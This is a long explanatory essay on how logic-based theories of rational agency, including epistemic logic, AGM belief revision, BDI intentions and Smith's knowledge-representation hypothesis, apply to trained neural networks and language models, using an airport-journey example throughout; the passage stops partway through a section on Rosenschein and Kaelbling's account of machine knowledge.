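# Machine Learning Without Explicit Beliefs and the Theory of Rational Agency

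## Stored beliefs and trained weights

Rational agency is the capacity to act for reasons, which means choosing actions that make sense given what one takes to be true and what one wants. Philosophers and computer scientists have often used logic to describe it. In logic-based artificial intelligence, a programmer writes an agent's beliefs as sentences in a formal language, and the agent (any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them) derives from those sentences what to do. In machine learning, a developer sets up a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the function's outputs are good enough to use, without anyone writing down beliefs. Today's most capable AI systems are built with machine learning, so it is an open question how much of the logical description still fits them.

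One of the oldest examples in AI shows the difference between stored beliefs and trained weights. In *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1959) explained how a machine might reason its way to an action, using the problem of a person who is sitting at a desk at home, has a car there, and wants to get to the airport.

### An agent that holds sentences

McCarthy proposed a program, the "advice taker", that would solve problems by manipulating sentences. Some of its premises are facts about where things are, such as `at(car, home)`, which means that the car is at home. Four more put the agent at the desk, the desk in the home, and both the home and the airport in the county. Other premises are rules. If one thing is at a second and the second is at a third, the first is at the third. The agent can walk between any two points in a walkable place. It can drive between any two points in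 a drivable place if the car is at the starting point and the agent is at the car. The home is walkable and the county is drivable, which is why the agent can walk to the car but not to the airport, as Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues explain in *Getting to the Airport*. Another sentence, `want(at(I, airport))`, states the goal.

The sentences that such an agent holds true make up its knowledge base. An inference is a step from these sentences to a new one that follows from them. McCarthy listed eight conclusions for the airport example. The agent works out that it can walk to the car and then drive to the airport, and where each move would leave it. It then combines the two moves into one plan and derives `do(go(desk, car, walking))`, which makes it start moving.

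The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a logic-based agent as repeating a cycle. The designer supplies an initial knowledge base, Δ₀. The agent reasons from Δ₀ to an adjusted knowledge base, Δ₁, and then acts. It senses the result as a set of new sentences, Γ₁, and adjusts its knowledge base again, so that Δ₂ = A[Δ₁ ∪ Γ₁], where A is whatever kind of reasoning the agent uses, not necessarily deduction.

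McCarthy wanted machines to use sentences because people can instruct such a machine by telling it things, even if they know little about how the program works. He even held that a program can learn something only if someone could have told it the same thing. He doubted the alternative, "nerve nets", because a change that is simple to describe in words, such as grasping a new principle in checkers, doesn't correspond to any simple change in a network's settings.

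The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, called McCarthy's proposal half-baked in *Discussion of the Paper*. He asked why the conclusion should be to walk to the car when a taxi might be cheaper, why the time of the flight was missing, and how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the few that mattered. McCarthy replied that he had offered the example as a way of thinking about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem. Decades later, Lifschitz and colleagues wrote a better set of sentences, including some saying that things stay where they are unless something moves them, and a program used the set to find the two-step plan. The researchers still had to choose the relevant premises by hand.

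For a fair comparison with a modern system, we will assume the agent also holds sentences about times: the flight leaves at nine, the drive takes forty minutes, and traffic is slow after seven. We will call it the logical agent.

### An agent trained on journeys

The trained agent has the same job and consists of a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, its weight. A unit multiplies each number that reaches it by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function g:

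`a_i = g(Σ_j W_ji a_j)`

Here `W_ji` is the weight on the connection from unit j to unit i, and `a_i` is the activation of unit i, the number it computes. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one journey to the next, while the activations change with every input.

What goes into this network is a string of numbers for the hour, the traveller's position, the weather, the place where the car stands and the destination. What comes out is a probability for each available action: walk to the car, drive on, call a taxi. To train it, a developer collects records of many journeys, each giving what the traveller had observed at every moment and what the traveller then did. The weights start at arbitrary values. The training procedure shifts them slightly, over and over, in whichever direction makes the recorded actions more probable. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models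 for Generalist Agents*, writes the aim of this method, behaviour cloning, as choosing the weights θ that maximise

`Σ log π_θ(a_t | h_t, g)`

where `h_t` is the history of observations and actions up to moment t, `g` is now the task, and `a_t` is the action in the record. The symbol π stands for the policy, the rule that takes an agent from what it has observed, and its goal, to an action. The logical agent has a policy as well. Its premises and its deductions together also lead from observations to actions, and an observer who saw only the journeys might be unable to tell the two agents apart.

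An agent trained only by copying can make a small mistake that takes it to a street the recorded travellers hardly ever visited, where its next choice is likely to be worse. Zhu points out that such an agent also has no explicit way of improving on the people it copies. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions itself and receives a numerical reward, for instance for reaching the gate in time. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two broad ways to use that experience. A model-based method first estimates what each action leads to and what reward it brings, then plans with the estimate. A model-free method learns directly how good each action is, or which one to take, without this estimate.

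A model-free method can store far fewer numbers. Suppose the journey has 1,000 possible situations and five actions in each. A full table of consequences needs a probability for every situation that might follow each action in each situation, which makes five million numbers. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, can use just 5,000, one score for each action in each situation. After each try, it moves the score for the action taken towards the reward just received plus the best score available in the next situation.

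"Model-free" describes the training procedure, though, not the trained network. The developers did not supply a separate predictor of consequences or explicitly train the network to learn one. Zhu allows that a policy may still contain an implicit model of the world, and researchers have looked for such models inside networks, with results that need separate discussion.

### Where language models fit

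A large language model is also a neural network. It is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Later stages adjust it using worked examples and rewards. When a traveller asks the model for a route, it generates the answer one token at a time, each based on all the text so far.

Developers call this use of a finished model "inference", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates with a request to plan a trip. This notion differs from McCarthy's. In machine learning, the word covers any run of a trained model, including one that produces nonsense. Whether anything in the run is also inference in the logician's sense is a separate question.

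Predicting text can amount to having a policy. Zhu considers a text that records a task followed by alternating observations and actions. A model that has learned to continue such texts uses the same weights to choose an action at some points and predict the consequence of one at others. Zhu cautions that a plausible continuation may still be wrong about what an unfamiliar action would lead to. The model becomes an agent when it is connected to software that carries out the actions it writes.

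Such an agent differs from McCarthy's in how it takes instruction. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe a traditional knowledge base by two services, Tell and Ask, and argue that a language model has no proper Tell. If a user tells the logical agent that the airport road has closed, it adds a sentence to its knowledge base and uses it in every later plan. A language model given the same news can use it for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change, so the next user gets no benefit. Developers can retrain the model on the new fact, but this is expensive and has effects well beyond that fact.

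Even where a language model's weights hold no sentences, the whole agent may have some. The typed message is itself a sentence, and some agents built on language models keep files of notes. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) covers one such system, Reflexion, which stores feedback in ordinary language and uses it as a belief base.

### Three readings of "non-representational"

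McCarthy believed that a logical account of a problem is worth having even when the finished program proves no theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003, revised February 2024) gives machine learning as the reason many researchers disagree. According to the entry, the products of machine learning "will typically bear no discernible relation to logic", and there will be no obvious way to understand them in declarative terms.

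That remark becomes ambiguous when it is shortened to the claim that trained systems are non-representational. The claim can mean that a system stores no sentences stating what it believes, that it has no internal representations of any kind, so that nothing inside it stands for the car, the road or the hour, or that it has representations that nobody can yet read. The last two meanings cannot both be true of the same system.

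Part of the difficulty is that "representation" has two senses. An explicit representation is a distinct part of a system that expresses a particular content and that the system uses as an expression of that content. *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* quotes Brian Cantwell Smith's version of the idea, which requires structures that outside observers naturally take to express what the system knows, and an internal process that works on those structures by their form alone. The logical agent's sentence about slow traffic after seven fits this description. An implicit representation is information that a system's state or behaviour carries although no distinct part expresses it. If the trained agent reliably leaves earlier on weekday mornings, its behaviour carries information about the traffic whether or not any part of the network expresses it.

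The file that holds the trained agent's weights contains numbers and no sentences. This settles the claim about stored sentences for this agent, but not whether something inside the network tracks the traveller's situation and guides the agent's choices. If the activation of one unit rises as the traveller runs late, and the agent takes the motorway whenever that activation is high, then something inside the network tracks lateness and influences the choice of road. The file would still be a long list of numbers if no such unit existed.

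If an examiner studies the activations for a month and finds no trace of lateness, the network may lack one, or it may spread the information over thousands of units in a pattern that the examiner's methods miss. The examiner can't determine which from the failed search alone. An unreadable system may also still store sentences. If every name in the logical agent's knowledge base were replaced with a random string, so that `at(car, home)` became `p471(c12, c90)`, and so on for ten million sentences, the agent would draw the same conclusions and take the same road, but a stranger who opened the knowledge base would have little idea what it was about.

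A system with no internal representations would have no stored sentences, since a stored sentence is one kind of representation, but it need not be hard to understand. For example, a simple device might turn left at every blue sign and reach the airport because the signs happen to lead there. Arguably nothing in the device represents the airport, yet anyone can quickly understand its single rule.

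Writers on language models often treat these matters as one. Bădică and colleagues call the model a black box and also describe its knowledge as implicit in the weights. Both descriptions may be right, but each needs its own evidence. The word "discernible" in the encyclopedia's remark refers to what people can make out, so the remark is compatible with a network full of representations. A system can also be closely related to logic without storing any sentences. The encyclopedia's entry on AI mentions a 1986 method of Rosenschein and Kaelbling in which the designer uses logic to specify a simple machine, which then runs with no logic inside it.

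It is therefore safest to use "non-representational learning" narrowly, to mean learning that stores no sentences stating beliefs. Whether the trained system has other internal representations still has to be determined.

### The question for theories of rational agency

Logical theories of agency, such as the formal logics of belief and intention, set conditions on a rational agent. For example, its beliefs must not contradict one another, or its actions must serve its goals if its beliefs are true. If an agent stores its beliefs as sentences, one can check these conditions by going through the sentences. A trained agent has no such list. Taken literally, Smith's hypothesis implies that a trained agent cannot reason intelligently about the world, because any process that does so must contain sentence-like structures.

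That denial was easier to accept when trained systems could do little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in July 2025 models from two companies reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best systems of the time completed only half of software tasks lasting a little over two hours. As of December 2026, the strongest systems often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. They still make mistakes, and their developers cannot fully explain how they work.

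A defender of the logical picture can answer that the conditions always applied to the content of an agent's beliefs, whatever their form, and that trained networks may meet these conditions in a form nobody has yet deciphered. A critic can answer that the conditions describe only one way of building an agent, and that rationality requires only acting well. A third answer is that the trained agent gets to the airport without being rational, much as the device with the blue signs does. Choosing among these answers requires a more exact statement of the logical theories' conditions.

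## What logic-based theories require of a rational agent

The conditions come from several theories that grew up separately. The oldest concerns what an agent believes at a single moment.

### Belief as a division of possible worlds

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka laid the foundations of modern epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, in a 1962 book. The logic's central notion is the possible world, a complete way things might be. On Hintikka's view, to say that someone believes something is to divide the possible worlds into those compatible with the person's beliefs and those that are not.

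Suppose that only two facts matter to an agent on its way to the airport: whether the road is open and whether the flight is on time. That gives four possible worlds. The agent has heard that the road is open but nothing about the flight, so two worlds remain compatible with its beliefs. The road is open in both, so the agent believes that it is open. The flight is on time in one and late in the other, so the agent has no belief about whether it is on time.

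The general definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) sets out in full, is:

`(M, w) ⊨ B_a φ if and only if (M, w′) ⊨ φ for every world w′ such that w R_a w′`

Here `B_a φ` means that agent a believes φ, and ⊨ means "makes true". The model M consists of a set of worlds, a record of the basic facts that hold in each, and the relation R_a. This relation links world w to world w′ if w′ is compatible with what the agent believes in w. The agent believes whatever is true in every world compatible with its beliefs.

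Theorists add further conditions by restricting R_a. If the agent's beliefs always leave at least one world open, it can never believe both φ and its negation, since no world makes both true. If R_a is transitive, meaning that a world reachable in two steps is also reachable in one, an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. Knowledge, unlike belief, requires the actual world to be among those left open, because nobody can know a falsehood. A theorist can accept some of these principles and reject others.

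One principle comes with the definition itself and can't be rejected separately:

`B_a(φ → ψ) → (B_a φ → B_a ψ)`

Suppose an agent believes φ and also believes that if φ then ψ. Both beliefs are true in every world that its beliefs leave open, so ψ is true in all of those worlds too, and the agent therefore believes ψ. The agent also believes every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all worlds. Together these two results yield closure, meaning that the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, however long the derivation.

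Philosophers call believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs logical omniscience, and no real agent has it. An agent that believed all of an airline's rules about crews, aircraft and rest hours would already believe every fact about which timetables those rules allow, though a planning department may need weeks to find an allowed timetable. Hintikka's early critics objected that this notion of belief was much too strong. Robert Stalnaker went further in 1991, arguing that a logically omniscient agent has nothing left to compute, so a logic that assumes such agents leaves out the activity that makes agents rational.

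Hintikka's formula describes what an agent's beliefs rule out, not how the agent stores them. Computer scientists later used the same idea to define knowledge for machines that store no sentences.

### Levesque's explicit and implicit beliefs

People who build knowledge bases have a narrower kind of belief in mind. In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) argued that the possible-worlds model does not capture it, and proposed a logic with two kinds of belief. An agent's explicit beliefs are the ones it actually holds, and its implicit beliefs are everything that must be true if the explicit ones are. Only the implicit beliefs have to be closed under logical consequence. Hintikka had suggested something similar as a possible reading of his own formula, though he did not favour it.

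Levesque's implicit beliefs are the logical consequences of an agent's explicit beliefs. They differ from implicit representations because the agent has them whether or not anything in its state or behaviour reflects them.

The technical problem was to let an agent miss some consequences of its beliefs without allowing its beliefs to be arbitrary. Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations, which can be incomplete, supporting neither the truth nor the falsity of a sentence, or incoherent, supporting both. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if every situation the agent leaves open supports that sentence's truth.

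An agent can explicitly believe that it is after seven, and that if it is after seven, traffic is slow, without explicitly believing that traffic is slow. Logicians treat the conditional as equivalent to "either it is not after seven or traffic is slow". An incoherent situation can support both "it is after seven" and "it is not after seven" while supporting nothing about traffic. Such a situation supports both of the agent's beliefs but not the conclusion, so if the agent does not rule it out, the agent does not explicitly believe that traffic is slow. The agent still believes this implicitly, because implicit belief depends only on coherent and complete worlds, and traffic is slow in all of those that fit its explicit beliefs.

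Levesque's logic makes reasoning much faster. If the knowledge base and the question are both lists of simple either-or statements, a program can settle whether explicit belief in one guarantees explicit belief in the other in time roughly proportional to the product of their lengths. A serious drawback is that an agent can fail to draw a one-step conclusion that any traveller would draw, yet must explicitly believe "it is after seven or the moon is made of cheese" as soon as it believes that it is after seven. People's lapses in reasoning don't follow that pattern. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) extends Levesque's logic to several agents with beliefs about one another's beliefs. It also tries a different approach, in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can explicitly believe anything involving it.

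The philosopher Isaac Levi defended closure by taking a closed set of beliefs to contain what an agent is committed to believing, which is usually more than it does believe (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006). Closure is then a standard for criticizing the agent. If a driver believes that the road closes at eight and that it is now nine, other people can fault the driver for setting out on it, even if the driver never put the two beliefs together.

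### Revising three stored sentences

Most of what an agent believes about the world will at some point turn out to be wrong, so a theory of rational belief also has to cover changes of mind. Suppose the logical agent stores three sentences:

- Today is a weekday (`d`).
- If today is a weekday, the airport road is open (`d → o`).
- If the airport road is open, the drive takes forty minutes (`o → f`).

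It follows that the drive will take forty minutes. A traffic service then reports that it won't (`¬f`). The agent cannot simply add this report to the other three sentences, because the four contradict one another, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of such cases in 1985, and it is known by their initials as AGM. Revision in this theory has two stages, which a formula called the Levi identity combines:

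`K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p`

K is the agent's set of beliefs and p is the new information. The agent first removes enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply p is false (÷), then adds p (+).

In the example, the agent's beliefs must stop implying `f`, but the agent should not give up more of them than necessary. Dropping any one of the three sentences is enough. If it drops the rule about forty minutes, it concludes that the road is open but its estimate of the driving time was wrong, and it leaves at a different hour. If it drops the rule about weekdays, it concludes that the road is closed and looks for another route. If it drops the belief that today is a weekday, it concludes that the road is closed and that today is Saturday or Sunday, so it should check the date on the ticket.

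Logic alone does not determine which sentence the agent should give up. AGM therefore gives the agent a selection function, which picks the best of the largest subsets that don't imply `f`. If it picks several, the agent keeps only the sentences they share. An agent that trusts its calendar more than either rule might pick the two subsets that contain `d`. They share only `d`, so the agent then believes that today is a weekday and that the drive won't take forty minutes, but has no opinion about the road.

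Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least useful first. On that view, an agent should generally keep a law of nature and give up a single fact. This advice suits laws of physics better than rules about roads. An agent that followed it mechanically would keep both of its unreliable rules about the airport road and conclude that it was mistaken about what day it was.

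AGM requires the result to satisfy six basic postulates, whatever the agent selects. In the table, Cn(X) stands for everything that follows logically from X.

| Postulate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | `K * p = Cn(K * p)` | The revised set contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | `p ∈ K * p` | The agent accepts the news. |
| Inclusion | `K * p ⊆ K + p` | It adds nothing beyond the news and what follows from the news together with its old beliefs. |
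| Vacuity | If `¬p ∉ K`, then `K * p = K + p` | If the news does not contradict its old beliefs, it gives none of them up. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is `K * p` | Consistent news never leaves it with a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then `K * p = K * q` | The wording of the news makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates relate revising by "p and q" to revising by p and then adding q. In Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's approach, a method of revision satisfies the six basic postulates if and only if some selection function generates it. Once the agent has drawn all the consequences, every outcome described above satisfies the postulates. They rule out certain ways of changing one's mind but leave the agent to choose between the calendar and the rules.

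Success is the most disputed of the six. It requires the agent to believe the traffic service even if the service is often wrong. Later theorists developed methods in which the agent compares the news with the beliefs it contradicts and may reject the news instead.

AGM's set K contains every consequence of the agent's beliefs, whereas the logical agent stores only three sentences, which theorists call a belief base. The encyclopedia's entry on belief revision gives an example of how much this difference can matter. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob holds the belief about the party and the belief that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Their beliefs have the same consequences. But when both learn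 that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to.

One can also describe the difference between Abe and Bob by giving them the same closed set of beliefs and different selection functions, so it does not prove that rational revision depends on which sentences an agent stores. Adam Grove showed in 1988 that one can even model revision without sentences. In his version, the worlds that fit the agent's beliefs lie at the centre of a set of nested spheres, with less similar worlds further out. On receiving news, the agent moves to the nearest worlds in which the news is true. Grove proved that this procedure yields exactly the AGM revisions that also satisfy the two supplementary postulates. Abe and Bob could therefore differ in which worlds each counts as near.

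Belief bases do have an advantage when an agent withdraws a belief without replacing it. For such cases AGM adds the Recovery postulate, under which an agent that gives up a belief and later regains it also regains everything it lost along with that belief. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later reports that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader would again believe that she had a son and a daughter, even though the only source for that is the novel. Revision on belief bases can avoid this result, but no one has yet found a plausible way to avoid it for closed sets.

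### What an intention adds

On a simple account of action, a rational agent does whatever it believes will best satisfy its desires. Decision theory makes this precise with probabilities and numerical values. The philosopher Michael Bratman objected in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that beliefs and desires are not enough to explain how agents with limited time manage to plan.

A traveller may want to save money by taking the bus and also want the comfort of a taxi. These desires conflict, but having both is not irrational. Once the traveller decides on the taxi, they have an intention and stop comparing prices unless something important changes. They must now work out which company to ring and when, and they no longer consider options such as lending a friend the cash for the fare. Someone who agrees to share the taxi can rely on the traveller's intention.

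Intentions must also meet stricter standards than desires. An agent can sensibly wish for a taxi while believing that none are running, but it would be a mistake to intend to take one. It is also a mistake to hold two intentions that cannot both succeed. Bratman's theory led to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a design that treats intentions as separate states instead of deriving them afresh at every moment from beliefs and desires.

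Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formally defined intention in terms of persistent goals in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). An agent has a persistent goal that p if it believes that p is not yet true, has chosen that p become true later, and will not drop this choice until it believes either that p has come true or that p never can. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing at the time that it was about to do it.

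Cohen and Levesque designed this definition partly to deal with side effects. A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that the filling will hurt, but does not intend to be in pain. If the dentist mentions a new anaesthetic, the patient stops expecting pain and does not try to cause it some other way. The definition can explain this because the patient stays committed to the filling after the belief changes and never had a lasting commitment to the pain.

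Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), treated intention as a basic notion with its own set of worlds, alongside those for belief and desire. Each world branches into many possible futures. They used this framework to compare degrees of commitment. A blindly committed traveller keeps trying to get a taxi until one arrives. A single-minded traveller gives up if they learn that all the drivers are on strike. An open-minded traveller also gives up if they no longer want to go.

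How committed a rational agent should be to its plans depends partly on how quickly those plans go out of date and how long it takes to make new ones. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested simulated agents on a grid where targets appeared and disappeared. Bold agents, which seldom stopped to reconsider their plans, scored higher when the grid changed slowly, while cautious agents did better when it changed fast.

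BDI logics have the same closure problem, since an agent defined in terms of worlds also intends everything that follows logically from its intentions. Rao and Georgeff explained in *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice* (1995) that their working systems, which were based on these theories, stored only simple facts about the current state of the world and chose among plans that programmers had written in advance. The systems did not prove theorems about their own beliefs and intentions. Their designers used the logic to describe how a good agent should behave, then wrote a faster program that approximated it.

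### Smith's two conditions

None of these theories by itself entails that a rational agent must contain sentences. That claim is part of a hypothesis about machines that Brian Cantwell Smith formulated in 1982. The version quoted in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* has two distinct parts.

The readability condition requires an intelligent system to have parts that "we as external observers naturally take to represent a propositional account" of what it knows. Someone who opened the system up could read those parts as statements.

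The causal condition requires the same parts to "play a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows the knowledge. "Formal" means that the system's internal process responds only to the shape of the symbols, not to their meaning. This condition does not depend on whether any outsider interprets the symbols.

The logical agent meets both conditions, but a system can meet just one. Suppose a programmer gives the trained agent a module that writes sentences about traffic to a file after each journey, and nothing in the agent uses the file. An outsider would naturally read the sentences as a statement of what the agent knows, but deleting them would not change any journey. The logical agent with random strings for names meets only the causal condition, since its sentences drive its behaviour but an outsider can't read them. Someone can check the readability condition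 by trying to read the relevant part of the system, but checking the causal condition requires changing that part and observing what the system then does.

Smith hypothesizes that any intelligent mechanical process must meet both conditions, which is a stronger claim than many logicians need. The computer scientist Vaishak Belle, in *On the relevance of logic for AI*, maintains that advocates of symbolic AI never explicitly claimed that human minds contain symbols. For Belle, logic is a way to write down what a system knows and to work out, under ideal conditions, what follows from it. An engineer can accept that without accepting that every intelligent mechanism, perhaps including a brain, must contain readable sentences.

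### Why designers chose sentences

Designers had practical reasons to store sentences, whatever they thought about minds in general.

A logical agent can use a single fact in many decisions. The sentence "the flight leaves at nine" helps it decide when to set out, whether to eat first and what to tell a friend meeting it at the airport. If the time changes, someone edits that one sentence and every later decision reflects the change. The earliest expert systems, programs meant to reproduce specialists' judgement in fields such as medicine, lacked this advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consisted entirely of procedural rules, with no separate store of background knowledge. Later systems had such a store, which made them easier to develop and modify.

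An agent that stores its beliefs as sentences can also take instruction. Belle, like McCarthy before him, counts this among the main benefits, along with outsiders' ability to scrutinise the system's beliefs. For instruction to work, the person giving it has to know how to write the sentence, and the sentence has to affect what the agent does.

Explanation also depends on both conditions. If a traveller asks why the agent set out at seven, the agent can list the premises it used: the flight time, the length of the drive and the slow traffic. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 stored each belief with the reasons that supported it. When one of those reasons failed, the program could find the beliefs that had depended on it and reconsider them. A list of premises explains the agent's departure only if the agent used them to decide. Otherwise, the list might persuade the traveller without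 giving the actual reason.

### Formalising common sense

To gain these benefits, someone first has to supply the sentences. This proved far harder than McCarthy's small set of premises suggested.

Part of the trouble was that classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In everyday planning, new information can remove one. A person can reasonably conclude that they can drive to the airport without first ruling out an earthquake, a meteor strike and a highway accident, then withdraw that conclusion on hearing of an earthquake. From about 1980, researchers developed nonmonotonic logics for such reasoning. In one general version, a conclusion follows if it holds in all the preferred cases that fit the premises, such as the most normal ones, even if it fails in a stranger case. Some researchers hoped that these logics would become a general method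 for reasoning under uncertainty, but by the end of the 1980s engineers had better results with probabilities in many applications.

Belle replies that logic and probability are compatible. A logical sentence can express that one event is more likely than another, or that an event has a probability of at most 0.6, and an agent can reason with that sentence as with any other. This answers the objection that logic cannot handle uncertainty, but it does not make the sentences any easier to find.

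Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, devised a problem that shows how many sentences it can take to formalize an everyday task. A cook cracks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, pulls the halves of the shell apart and lets the contents drop into the bowl. A good formal account should entail that this works. It should also give the right answer for Davis's variations, in which the cook brings the egg down very slowly, the bowl is made of paper or is upside down, the egg is hard-boiled, or the cook tries the same thing with a coconut.

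Most adults answer Davis's questions at once, but their answers draw on knowledge of how shells break, how liquids fall, what containers do and how hard different materials are. Vladimir Lifschitz, Leora Morgenstern and Murray Shanahan each published axioms for the problem. Morgenstern's article, *Mid-Sized Axiomatizations of Commonsense Problems* (2001), runs to about fifty pages. The published solutions covered the standard case and only some of the variations. New variations tended to require new axioms, which could interact badly with the old ones. Current language models can answer most of the questions in a sentence or two without anyone having written axioms about eggs for them.

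The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, whom Belle quotes at length, concludes from such experiences that handcrafted programs succeeded in simple, controlled settings but failed in the real world because the real world is too complex for a short description. Belle disputes how much follows from this. People worked out the principles of calculation and built calculators long before they understood much about neurons. An exact theory of correct reasoning can be valuable even if no one can use it to write down everything a cook knows.

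### The cost of working out consequences

An agent with all the right sentences still has to find out what follows from them. Premises entail a conclusion if no possible case makes the premises true and the conclusion false. In propositional logic, sentences are built only from basic facts and the words "and", "or" and "not". With n basic facts, there are 2ⁿ possible cases. With 100, there are more than 10³⁰, far too many to check one by one.

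An agent can often do much better than that, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every input. The problem is coNP-complete. A single case that makes the premises true and the conclusion false shows that the conclusion does not follow, and anyone can check such a case quickly. When the conclusion does follow, no known kind of proof is always that short. "Complete" means that every other problem of this type can be translated into this one, so a fast method for entailment would be a fast method for all of them. It would also settle an open question by showing that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

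Until recently, many computer scientists believed a much more specific claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, every method for solving a problem called 3-SAT needs at least `2^(cn)` steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. 3-SAT is the problem of whether any assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which offers at most three alternatives. It is closely tied to entailment, because premises entail a conclusion exactly when no assignment satisfies both the premises and the conclusion's negation.

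The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026, with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm solves such problems, with n basic facts and m conditions of any fixed size, in time

`(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)`

The exponent still increases with n, but eventually more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which one of the company's Claude models found. Propositional entailment is therefore not known to need exponential time. According to Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time as far as anyone knows.

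For an agent on its way to the airport, the refutation makes no practical difference. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm just tries every case unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ basic facts and conditions, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind many practical solvers. A solver of this kind tries out values one after another. When it reaches a contradiction, it works out which combination of values caused it and adds a condition that rules that combination out. Such solvers handle many very large problems quickly but fail on some much smaller ones.

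McCarthy's sentences go beyond propositional logic because they include general rules about any two places. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide every question of entailment for unrestricted sentences of this kind, no matter how long it runs. A designer can avoid this limit by restricting the agent to a fixed, finite list of places and objects, but this brings back the propositional problem, often with a very large number of basic facts.

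These limits apply to trained networks as much as to knowledge bases. Any program that always decided propositional entailment in polynomial time would prove that P = NP, whether it was written by hand or trained. Full closure is therefore too much to require of any machine's actual beliefs, unless P = NP. Consistency is no easier to guarantee, because checking whether a large set of propositional sentences is consistent is a satisfiability problem.

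## Knowing and inferring without stored sentences

Part of the logical tradition never required an agent to store sentences. Hintikka defined belief by the possible worlds that an agent leaves open, and a designer can apply the same idea to a machine that stores no sentences. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, objected that AI researchers counted a machine as knowing a fact only if it stored a sentence stating the fact or could derive one from its other sentences. He instead proposed to analyse knowledge as a relation between the machine's state and the state of its environment over time. The designer then uses logic to describe the machine, which need not contain any logical sentences itself.

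### Stored, derivable and carried information

The logical agent on its way to the airport stores the sentence that traffic is slow after seven. It doesn't store the sentence that traffic is slow at half past seven, but it can derive that in one step. Other facts take many more steps to derive, and some would take more than any computer could perform.

Suppose a car's fuel warning lamp lights up only when the tank is nearly empty. The lit lamp then carries the information that the tank is nearly empty, even though no part of the car contains a sentence about fuel. This is implicit representation, and it depends on a correlation between the lamp and the tank.

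A stored sentence may lack such a correlation. If the airport road closes overnight and nobody tells the logical agent, the sentence "the road is open" stays in its knowledge base. The agent can still derive other sentences from it, but the presence of the sentence no longer guarantees that the road is open.

### The machine and the door

Imagine a storeroom with a light that comes on when the door opens and goes off a minute after it closes. A small machine in the room has two states. It enters state 0 as soon as the door opens and state 1 half a minute after the door closes. If nothing ever breaks, only four combinations are possible:

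| Machine's state (m) | Door | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | closed | on |
| 1 | closed | off |
| 0 | open | on |
| 0 | closed | on |

Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, give a definition that settles what such a machine knows:

`s ⊨ K(x, p) if and only if s′ ⊨ p for every possible world state s′ in which x has the same value as in s`

Here x is any part of the machine that can take different values, and a world state covers both the machine and its surroundings. `K(x, p)` means that x carries the information that p. When x is the whole machine, we can say the machine knows p.

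In state 1 the machine knows that the door is closed, because the door is closed in both combinations that contain state 1. It doesn't know whether the light is on. In state 0 all it knows about the room is that the light is on, because the light is on in both combinations that contain state 0 but the door is open in only one.

This is Hintikka's definition with the links between world states chosen in advance, so that two states are linked whenever x has the same value in both. Several properties follow from that choice.

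Whatever the machine knows is true. The actual world state is always one of those in which x has its actual value, so if p holds in all of them, it holds in the actual one.

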